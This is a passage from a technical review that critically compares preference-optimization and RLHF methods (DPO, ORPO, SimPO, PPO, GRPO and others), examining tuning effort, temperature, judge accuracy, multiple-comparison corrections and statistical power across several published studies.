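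ORPO's 3.46-point gain depends on a single training run. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report the mean of each method's three best configurations, which is 25.67% for ORPO. Since the best scored 28.25%, the second and third must average 24.4%. ORPO reached 24.8% at β = 1, which is above that average, so the β = 1 run must be the second best. If they trained every combination in the grid, only one of the 20 runs with another β beat it. The gap is about three standard errors, so chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it, but an unusually good training run might, and they didn't repeat the run with another seed. ASFT's gain is much more robust, because its second and third configurations average 20.0%, still more than 7 points above its result at β = 1.

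### How equal the tuning was

The other six methods are DPO, SimPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. IPO compares two answers as DPO does, but aims for a fixed gap between their log-ratios. NCA and APO-Zero use DPO's log-ratios and score each answer separately. The researchers class Cal-DPO as pointwise, though it combines a DPO-style comparison with a separate target for each answer. At the small β that worked well for it, those targets dominate the loss.

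The plan was to try at least six values of β for every method, and four learning rates with each value. Each method had its own range of β, with the largest value 40 to 500 times the smallest. On the summarizing task, a range was extended when the best β lay near its edge. These ranges are much more even across methods than those of Ahrabian and colleagues, who gave one method a 50-fold range and another a 2.5-fold range.

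In practice, the number of tuning runs differed by method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the published grids imply 7 runs for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, 24 each for ORPO, ASFT and Cal-DPO, 28 for APO-Zero and 36 for NCA. SimPO had only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β, both based on Meng and colleagues' advice. The DPO and IPO grids left out the lowest learning rate because both methods' results had been getting worse as the learning rate fell.

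These differences matter little for the conclusions. If all configurations were equally good and had independent errors, the best of 36 would look only about 0.6 points better than the best of 7. The four pointwise methods also had more runs in total than the four pairwise methods (112 against 67), so they had more chances to score well by luck, and they still lost.

The learning rate grid is a bigger worry. On Llama 3.1 8B, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. Both groups might have done better with learning rates outside the grid, and the results don't show which would have improved more.

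### No clear winner over DPO

On TL;DR, GPT-4o compared 500 of each model's summaries with reference summaries. The chat models trained on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback.

| Method | Objective | TL;DR, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 ± 0.6 | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) |
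| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 0.8 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 ± 0.5 | 28.3 ± 0.7 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 ± 0.5 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 20.8 ± 0.8 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) |

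The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled and followed by standard errors, and the Arena-Hard ranges are confidence intervals. Neither the standard errors nor the confidence intervals include variation between training runs.

On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On the 3B chat model, DPO has the highest length-controlled win rate, but the best and worst methods differ by only 1.1 points. On the 8B model, three methods beat DPO, by at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. The standard error of the difference there is about 1 point if the errors are independent.

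On the 8B model, ORPO's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 28.6% and DPO's was 23.7%, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. That is hard to dismiss as chance, even though ORPO was the best of seven rivals. But most of the difference disappears when the benchmark adjusts for length, which suggests that ORPO's answers were longer. The difference also depends on the same lucky-looking run.

SimPO's result is the most informative because Meng and colleagues had tested it with the earlier Llama 3 8B and much the same data. In their tests, SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, but here the leads are 0.8 and 2.5. One likely reason is DPO's β, which worked best at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, well below the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that researchers usually try. If DPO works best with such small values on this kind of data, many earlier papers compared their new method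 with a poorly tuned DPO baseline. This remains a conjecture because the two studies also differ in the version of Llama and the details of fine-tuning.

### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

On the 8B model, by contrast, the pairwise methods beat the pointwise ones on average, by 5.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 7.4 on the raw version and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. They also lead on MT-Bench with a different judge, Kimi K2.5. On each of these measures, the worst pairwise method beats the best pointwise one.

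Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the grouping with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and only one puts the top four together, so a random division would do this with probability 1/70, or 0.014. On the 3B model, the groups separate just as completely on raw AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but the average leads are only about 1.5 points. The length-controlled lead is 0.5 points (p = 0.057), and there is essentially no lead on MT-Bench.

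The p-values are weaker evidence than they look. The four measures evaluate the same trained models, so a lucky or unlucky training run affects all of them. The pairwise methods also share features other than being pairwise. A cleaner test uses the same score in both losses and changes only whether the loss compares the preferred response with the rejected one. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, but only ORPO makes this comparison, and it leads by 7.4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with the 8B model.

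Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the same test on mathematics, which needs no judge because a program can check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and averaged the share of correct answers over six sets of problems. They also took two more scores, from the DPO variants AlphaPO and f-DPO, and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each.

| Score in the loss | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
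|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO's score | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| f-DPO's forward-KL score | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.6 points at 7B and 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14B. The standard deviations over four seeds were 0.1 to 0.7 points, but the seeds appear to vary how answers were generated, not how the models were trained. DPO scored 30.2% at 7B and 32.8% at 14B, and no method scored higher at either size.

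The mathematics results also limit the claim that the choice of score hardly matters. The popular scores, DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's log-odds, are about equally good, but with the forward-KL score, even the pairwise loss falls 4.4 points behind DPO at 14B. That gap is larger than any between pairwise and pointwise versions in the table.

### Prompt bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pairwise advantage to prompt-specific bias, the tendency of a model to give high scores to all answers to some prompts and low scores to all answers to others. Suppose the winner and loser score 3 and 2 on one prompt, and −2 and −3 on another. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference, which is 1 both times, so raising or lowering both scores in a pair equally doesn't change the loss. ASFT trains every winner toward a positive score and every loser toward a negative one. With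 β = 1, it pushes the loser's score down on the first prompt about 19 times as hard as it pushes the winner's up, so the pair's average score tends to fall. On the second prompt the strengths are reversed, and the average tends to rise. Neither shift is needed, because the model already ranks both pairs correctly.

These shifts do no harm if the model has capacity to spare, but on harder tasks the correction competes with learning which answer is better. The plain-language summary of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* therefore places the advantage mainly on tasks of medium difficulty.

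Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea on tiny neural networks that learned to rank pairs of artificial answers, with 1,000 runs per configuration. Without prompt bias, all the losses were equally accurate. When they added bias by raising the scores of both answers on half the prompts, the methods' accuracy overlapped with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and all the methods converged above four. They compare these three results to those for the 3B chat model, the 8B chat model and summarization, respectively.

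The mechanism is believable, but that matching was done after the results were known. The researchers also measured prompt bias in the trained language models. On the 8B chat model, the pairwise methods left more of this bias in place, as the account predicts, but the other two settings gave mixed results. A stronger test would use a much larger model on the same chat data, where the account implies that the pointwise methods should catch up. The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters.

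Their conclusion also covers only training on fixed pairs of answers with the winner labeled. In *Reward Alignment Optimization*, Li, Leng and colleagues propose a pointwise method in which a reward model sets a target probability for each answer. They object that pairwise losses can reduce the probability of the preferred answer, since the gap between the two answers still grows if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. A pointwise method with the extra information from a reward model could do better than the four methods tested here.

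### Win rate against KL divergence

A table of win rates doesn't show how far each model moved from the reference model. Suppose two models both win 27% of comparisons, one with a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model and the other with 60. If the two earn the same reward, the first is better under the standard objective of reward minus a KL penalty, for any positive penalty weight β. Because it has changed less, it has had less opportunity to lose other abilities or to learn habits that raise only the judge's ratings.

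Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore plotted win rate against KL divergence from the reference model for models trained with different values of β. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A method with a higher front wins more often at the same KL divergence. On the 8B chat model, the pairwise methods had the higher front, although the confidence intervals overlapped. On the 3B models, neither group was clearly ahead.

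The plots are less reliable at low KL divergence because, for each β, the researchers kept only the learning rate with the highest win rate. They would have discarded a run with a lower learning rate that won nearly as often with half the KL divergence, even though it might belong on the front. The fronts are therefore better evidence of how far a method had to move from the reference model to reach its highest win rates than of how well it can do while staying close to that model.

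### What a user without a search can expect

Giving each method a similar search stops a researcher from winning by neglecting the baseline. But the winning configuration is still a peak, and the best β varied a great deal from one setting to another:

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 1 | 0.5 |
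| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.001 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 |

The best learning rate also varied. For DPO, it was 0.000001 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.0000003 on Mistral 7B, the highest and lowest values searched. ORPO's best β values for chat and summarizing are within a factor of four of each other, but a β of 0.5 carried over from those tasks to mathematics would be 100 to 500 times the best value. The published win rates don't show how much worse the results would be.

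One run took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so DPO's 18 runs on the 8B model would take two to five days on such a machine. A user who can't run that many needs results other than the peak, such as the percentiles that Ahrabian and colleagues reported, or a comparison at one fixed configuration. The mean of each method's three best configurations gives a little of this information. ORPO has the highest peak on the 8B chat model, at 28.3%, but the lowest such mean of the four pairwise methods, at 25.7%, compared with 26.2% for DPO, 27.0% for SimPO and 27.1% for IPO. All four still beat every pointwise method, the best of which averages 22.8%.

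## Reinforcement learning against DPO across temperatures, tasks and rewards

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared methods that all learn from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write new answers throughout training. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether DPO beats reinforcement learning, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in temperature, task, reward and tuning effort.

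### Two temperature curves

Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts, once with PPO and once with DPO, starting both runs from the same fine-tuned model. They sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1 and had GPT-4 compare them with human-written ones. At temperature T, a word with probability p is sampled with probability proportional to p^(1/T). T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely word approaches 1. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, T = 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%.

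At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and PPO won 57%, its best result at any temperature. Rafailov and colleagues treat 0.25 as DPO's best temperature in their human study, so DPO's peak may be slightly above 61%. DPO's win rate fell much less at higher temperatures, while PPO's could fall as low as the original GPT-J's. PPO's temperature-1 summaries beat its temperature-0 summaries only 12% of the time according to GPT-4, and 17% according to human raters. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the 12% figure implies that PPO's win rate against the human-written summaries fell from 57% to about 15%.

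The 4-point gap at temperature 0 therefore understates DPO's lead at high temperatures. It is still a reasonable guide for someone who wants one good summary, because they can choose a low temperature without retraining the model. Someone who wants several different drafts needs a higher temperature and would have much more reason to prefer DPO.

Lower temperatures usually help on this task, and *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reports the same trend for several direct methods. One likely reason is that mistakes accumulate. If unsuitable words have a combined probability of 2% at every step, 64% of 50-word summaries sampled at temperature 1 will contain at least one. But PPO trains a model on its own sampled answers, often at temperature 1, so a collapse at that temperature is surprising. It may be specific to this training run rather than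 a general fault of PPO.

The choice of temperature can also change the verdict between a method and its own variant:

| Comparison | T = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR-PPO's win rate against PPO | 48 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 64 | 58.4 |
| ODPO's win rate against DPO | 51 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 57 | 53.6 |

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that VR-PPO, a modified PPO, wins at four temperatures and narrowly loses at temperature 0, where Rafailov and colleagues' PPO did best. A test at temperature 0 alone would not have shown the gain.

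The ODPO results, from *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), are less convincing. ODPO is a DPO variant that sets its margin from human ratings of the summaries. The test used 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of 5 points. If the two methods were equally good and the five results were independent, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one reached 62%. The mean of 53.6% is also compatible with no difference between them.

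In their one test on a different task, Rafailov and colleagues had the two models trained on Reddit posts summarize news articles, and compared the results with the published summaries. DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26% at temperature 0, and 31% and 23% at temperature 0.25. DPO therefore still led on the new task, at least for these two models. For dialogue, they had no working PPO model to compare. They tried one that others had published, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B.

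### A better-tuned PPO

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached the opposite verdict on dialogue, safety and programming:

| Task and model | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Average score from a separate reward model | 0.611 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| APPS introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts | 34.2% | 44.4% |
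| CodeContest, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 | 0.0% | 22.4% |

The DPO result on APPS comes from an iterative version trained on pairs of the model's own programs. On both programming tasks, DPO did worse than the fine-tuned starting model, which scored 38.6% and 15.2%. Test cases determine whether a program works, so these results don't depend on a judge's preferences.

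Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's success to three changes. They normalized the advantages (how much better each answer scored than expected), used much larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model toward the model being trained. These changes explain PPO's win over DPO on code but not on dialogue. On the introductory APPS problems, they raised PPO from 18.0%, far below its starting model, to 44.4%. On dialogue, PPO was already well ahead of DPO without them, and they raised its average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

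The direct comparison on dialogue supports PPO less strongly than the reward scores do. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30. The other 28 were counted as ties because its choice changed with the order of the answers. PPO's 12-point lead has a standard error of 8.4 points. Human raters gave similar results, preferring PPO on 45 prompts and DPO on 29, with 26 ties.

Xu and colleagues also tuned DPO less than PPO, fixing its β at 0.1 and its learning rate at 0.000001 and varying only the batch size. In a separate test on dialogue, they tried β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and DPO's average reward stayed between 0.597 and 0.611. PPO earned a higher reward of 0.629 even at its worst β. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that DPO on chat data worked best at β values between 0.003 and 0.01, so the values in this test may have been too high for DPO.

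### Why the starting model matters

DPO depended much more than PPO on the starting model. When Xu and colleagues trained the pretrained Code Llama 13B with DPO, it solved 0.24% of APPS problems, compared with 12.8% when they first fine-tuned it on similar programs. With PPO, it solved 13.8% without that fine-tuning and 15.1% with it.

They explain this with a simple example. Suppose a reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each and never writes C, and the only training pair has A beating B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever B's probability falls to zero, even if the model writes A 10% of the time and C 90%. PPO cannot produce that model, because the KL penalty is infinite for writing an answer the reference model never writes. Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but DPO can still shift probability to answers absent from its data.

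*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO, in a theoretical analysis, as sensitive to errors in the reward model and DPO as sensitive to a badly specified reference model. If that is right, neither method should win everywhere, because the outcome depends on whether the reward model or the reference model is worse in a given project.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) contains a recent example of such a reversal. It compares DPO with a baseline labelled "direct reward" on HH-RLHF, using models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. The win rates are against each family's original chat model and exclude ties.

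| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |

DPO is 8 points ahead on Qwen and 22 points behind on Gemma. Both gaps are much larger than the uncertainty from 800 comparisons per model. On Qwen, DPO added only 3 points to the fine-tuned model's win rate to reach 82.0%. Without the fine-tuning stage, it won 46.9% of the time.

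### Eighteen algorithms and a common grid

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, attempted a much broader comparison. They report more than 3,500 training runs, all starting from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters that had already learned the task in question. They used three combinations of task and reward:

- summarizing Reddit posts from TL;DR, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model;
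- the same task with a rule-based reward, which combines word overlap with a human summary and a penalty for length;
- dialogue from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with a reward model.

For each algorithm, they planned a grid of 27 configurations, combining three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a hyperparameter specific to that algorithm. They chose the algorithm-specific hyperparameters after consulting the algorithms' inventors.

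Spangher and colleagues first narrowed down their runs using the reward and ROUGE-LSum, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference text. They then compared the selected models with the starting model on 200 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge. The win rate did not determine which configuration they kept, so it should have little selection bias. But the first step may have discarded the runs with the highest win rates. Overlap with a reference is a poor measure of how good a chat answer is, and the researchers warn that some models earned high rewards by repeating the same text.

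The equal grid was also more useful to some algorithms than others. PPO's specific hyperparameter was the temperature for generating text, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. The grid included no temperature below 1 and left out batch size, the change that helped PPO most on code in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Unusually, the DPO in this study collects new preferences during training, so its results don't carry over directly to DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

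### The best configuration moves

The best weight for the KL penalty often changed with the task or the reward:

| Algorithm | TL;DR, rule-based reward | TL;DR, reward model | Dialogue, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| IPO | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DPO's best weight went from the lowest value in the grid to the highest when only the reward changed. When the task changed from summarizing to dialogue, the weight stayed at 0.30, but the hyperparameter specific to DPO went from 0 to 0.5. REINFORCE with baseline kept the same configuration throughout, which would make it convenient for someone who can't retune for each task.

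These shifts are weaker evidence of sensitivity than they appear, because when configurations are almost equally good, the one that scores best can be a matter of chance. Spangher and colleagues don't report how much worse DPO would do on one task with the configuration chosen on another. Their win rates therefore reflect tuning on each task separately and don't predict the results of using one configuration for all tasks.

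The published details also conflict. The number of algorithms is seventeen in the abstract, sixteen in the introduction and eighteen in the table of win rates. The figure of sixteen probably comes from *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a workshop abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the study. The stated learning rates are 0.0000001, 0.000001 and 0.00001, yet the best configurations for IPO, deep Q-networks and several other algorithms use 0.0000005. If only some algorithms were tried with this extra value, the search was not equal across algorithms. Eighteen algorithms with 27 configurations each on three combinations would need 1,458 runs, less than half the reported total, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining runs.

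The paper describes DPO's specific hyperparameter as a weight that ties the model to its starting point, and its best value on both TL;DR combinations is 0. In the standard DPO loss, β = 0 would make the loss constant at log 2, and the model would learn nothing. The paper's hyperparameter must therefore differ from the standard β, so a reader could not safely copy these values into ordinary DPO software.

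### Win rates by task

Spangher and colleagues give win rates against the starting model for the two combinations with a reward model. They scored the answers with the 7-billion-parameter judge and also with a 2-billion-parameter one. These are ten of the eighteen algorithms, ordered by their mean under the larger judge:

| Algorithm | TL;DR, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge | Mean, 7B judge | TL;DR, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge |
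|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 | 71.5 | 65 | 63 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 | 69.0 | 62 | 67 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 | 69.0 | 66 | 64 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 | 65.5 | 60 | 62 |
| Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) | 61 | 66 | 63.5 | 58 | 61 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 | 63.0 | 64 | 52 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 | 60.0 | 66 | 48 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 | 58.5 | 54 | 57 |
| General preference optimization (GPO) | 64 | 49 | 56.5 | 61 | 46 |
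| Deep Q-networks | 35 | 42 | 38.5 | 32 | 36 |

RSO discards weaker answers and trains on better ones, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. GPO includes DPO and IPO as special cases. Deep Q-networks, an older technique from game-playing research, learn to predict the value of each possible next step.

GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline stay near the top on both tasks. IPO ties for second on TL;DR under the larger judge but comes thirteenth on dialogue, although the abstract lists it first among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms. Best-of-N cloning, also on the abstract's list, falls from fifth on TL;DR to the middle of the ranking on dialogue.

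### What a judge that is right 70% of the time can resolve

Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right 70% of the time. Suppose the other 30% are random errors, equally likely whichever answer deserves to win. If the true win rate is θ, the judge finds a win either by recognizing a real one or by misreading a loss:

expected measured win rate = 0.7 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.4 × θ

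A true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, 80% as 62%, and 100% as 70%. Random errors of this kind shrink a measured gain but can't create one, since a true 50% still appears as 50%.

Solving the formula for the true win rate gives (measured rate − 0.3)/0.4, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by 2.5. With 200 prompts, the 95% range around a measured win rate near 50% is about 7 points either way, which becomes about 17 points for the true rate. A measured 54% would then correspond to a true 60%, with a range from roughly 43% to 77%. The 200 prompts are about as informative as 32 prompts with a perfect judge, and estimating the true rate to within 7 points would take 1,250 prompts with the imperfect judge.

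Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, but they don't state how large a difference. At the usual 5% significance level, 200 prompts give that chance when the expected measured win rate is about 60%. With this judge, the true win rate would have to be 75% to produce that measured rate, so a true win rate of 60% would usually go undetected.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general version of the formula. They developed it for answers that are either correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for wins and losses. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge recognizes a win and q₀ the probability that it recognizes a loss. Then

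θ = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the two probabilities differ, errors no longer cancel at 50%. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, two equally good models would appear to split 60–40.

Researchers also have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval. For example, if both probabilities are 70% and the estimates come from 100 labelled wins and 100 labelled losses, the interval around a true win rate of 60% widens from 17 points either way to about 24.

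Such wide ranges make the correction less useful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested the correction on comparisons between real models that people had also judged, and found the intervals too wide to be informative in practice. Other methods that combine the judge's verdicts with human labels gave narrower intervals that still contained the true win rate. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased if the labelled examples differ from the test prompts. They also propose spending more of the labelling budget on whichever kind of example, wins or losses, contributes more to the uncertainty.

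### Whether the errors are symmetric

GRPO's 75% on TL;DR is higher than the 70% that a perfect model could expect under this judge. The excess is only 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it, but only if GRPO truly beat its starting model on nearly every prompt. If its true win rate were a more believable 90%, the expected result would be 66%, and 75% would be 2.7 standard errors too high. Either the judge was more than 70% accurate on these answers, or its errors favoured GRPO.

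The two judges' win rates suggest that at least one judge is biased for or against trained models, whatever their quality. If both made symmetric errors and the larger judge made fewer, its win rates should be further from 50%, higher for good models and lower for bad ones. Instead, the larger judge gave a higher win rate in 35 of the 36 comparisons and the same win rate in the other, with an average difference of about 4 points. Even deep Q-networks, which lose clearly under both judges, did better under the larger one.

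A correction based on the 70% may also be too large. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other. Two people chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time, but either one would still give the right win rate on average. If the judge's 30% error rate comes mostly from disagreements of this kind, the measured win rates need little correction. Lee and colleagues set this problem aside by treating the human label as the truth.

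The judge's accuracy also varies with the models being compared. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% of prompts when comparing DPO with PPO, but on 85% when comparing PPO at temperature 1 with PPO at temperature 0, where the difference in quality was obvious. A single accuracy figure therefore can't be used to correct eighteen win rates that range from 35% to 75%.

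### Which parts of the ranking hold up

DPO, GRPO, RSO and both versions of REINFORCE have win rates of at least 58% on both tasks and under both judges. With 200 prompts, chance could plausibly produce a win rate of up to about 57%, so these five methods probably improve on the starting model. If the judges' errors are symmetric, the true gains are larger than the measured ones. If the judges favour trained models by 4 points, the lowest results for RSO and one version of REINFORCE fall within the range of chance, but those for the other three do not. Deep Q-networks made the model worse on both tasks.

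These results do not establish a ranking among the leading algorithms. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on TL;DR has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the errors are independent, and DPO leads by one point on dialogue. Because every algorithm was compared with the same opponent, results for each prompt would allow a more precise paired comparison, but the paper reports only totals.

PPO's deficit is better supported. Under the larger judge, PPO trails DPO by 11 points on TL;DR and 10 on dialogue. Each gap is a little over two standard errors, and the combined gap is about three. A judge that favours all trained models equally would not produce this difference. However, the result applies to PPO with this grid and DPO with fresh preferences, so it doesn't overturn Xu and colleagues' result on the same dialogue data. It also isn't evidence against reinforcement learning in general, since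 GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline do as well as DPO.

IPO's win rate is 18 points lower on dialogue than on TL;DR, a gap of 3.7 standard errors, and the gap is the same under the smaller judge. GPO's is 15 points lower under both judges. Both judges scored the same trained models, so their agreement doesn't rule out an unlucky training run on dialogue. Still, IPO's mean win rate of 60% poorly predicts its result on either task.

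Spangher and colleagues report no win rates for the models trained with the rule-based reward, so it remains unclear whether the ranking holds when the reward changes.

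## Twenty DPO variants with five seeds each

An unlucky training run may explain IPO's poor result on dialogue in Spangher and colleagues' study, but only more runs with other seeds could show whether it does. The seed determines the random choices in training, mainly the order in which the model sees the examples. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained DPO and 19 variants five times each, with one fixed configuration per method.

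The study is a single-author preprint. It measures accuracy on school mathematics problems, not a win rate, so it can't show which method's answers people would prefer. But marking the answers doesn't require a judge, which makes the randomness of training easier to see.

### One configuration and 100 runs

All 100 runs started from Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model. Li built preference pairs from a model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and tested each trained model on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. In testing, each model always produced its most likely next word, so generating the answers involved no randomness.

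Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a similar search, but Li did no tuning, and the paper describes the hyperparameters as each method's published defaults. Each result is therefore an average over seeds at a single configuration. These are ten of the twenty methods:

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
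| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is a method's standard deviation over its n runs. For ORPO the standard error is √((0.60² + 2.27²)/5), or 1.05 points, so its lead over DPO is 3.9 standard errors. That would be very strong evidence with many runs, but five runs give only rough estimates of the standard deviations, and the test allows for this. The resulting p-value of 0.013 means that two methods with the same true mean would differ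 by at least this much about 1.3% of the time.

### The correction for 19 comparisons

Researchers usually call a single planned comparison significant if p is below 0.05, but Li made 19 comparisons. If no variant differed from DPO and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the comparisons are related, as they are here because all 19 use the same five DPO runs.

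ORPO's p-value is five times the corrected threshold. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO after the correction, and it is worse, so no variant significantly beats DPO. Without the correction, ORPO and DPOP would both have counted as improvements. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, leads to the same conclusion. ORPO would have needed a p-value of 0.0053 or less to be significant under that method.

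ORPO attracts attention because it ranked first, and chance alone would make the best of 19 equally good variants look about 1.8 points better than it is. Someone who had planned to test only ORPO would not need to correct for this. One reason to still take ORPO's lead seriously is that its loss includes ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers. In Li's other runs at this size, fine-tuning alone reached 54.4%, compared with 49.1% for DPO.

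### What five runs can detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The paper claims that five seeds give 80% power for differences of 1 point or more, which it equates with a Cohen's d of at least 0.8. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation between runs.

That claim is wrong. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, a 1-point difference is a d of only 0.44. Even for a d of 0.8, five runs per method give about 20% power at the ordinary threshold and 2% at the corrected one. The next table gives the approximate power for several true gains, assuming both methods vary as much as DPO.

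| True gain over DPO | Power at p < 0.05 | Power at p < 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9% | under 1% |
| 2 points | 23% | 2% |
| 4 points | 69% | 17% |
| 6 points | 96% | 51% |
| 8 points | over 99% | 84% |

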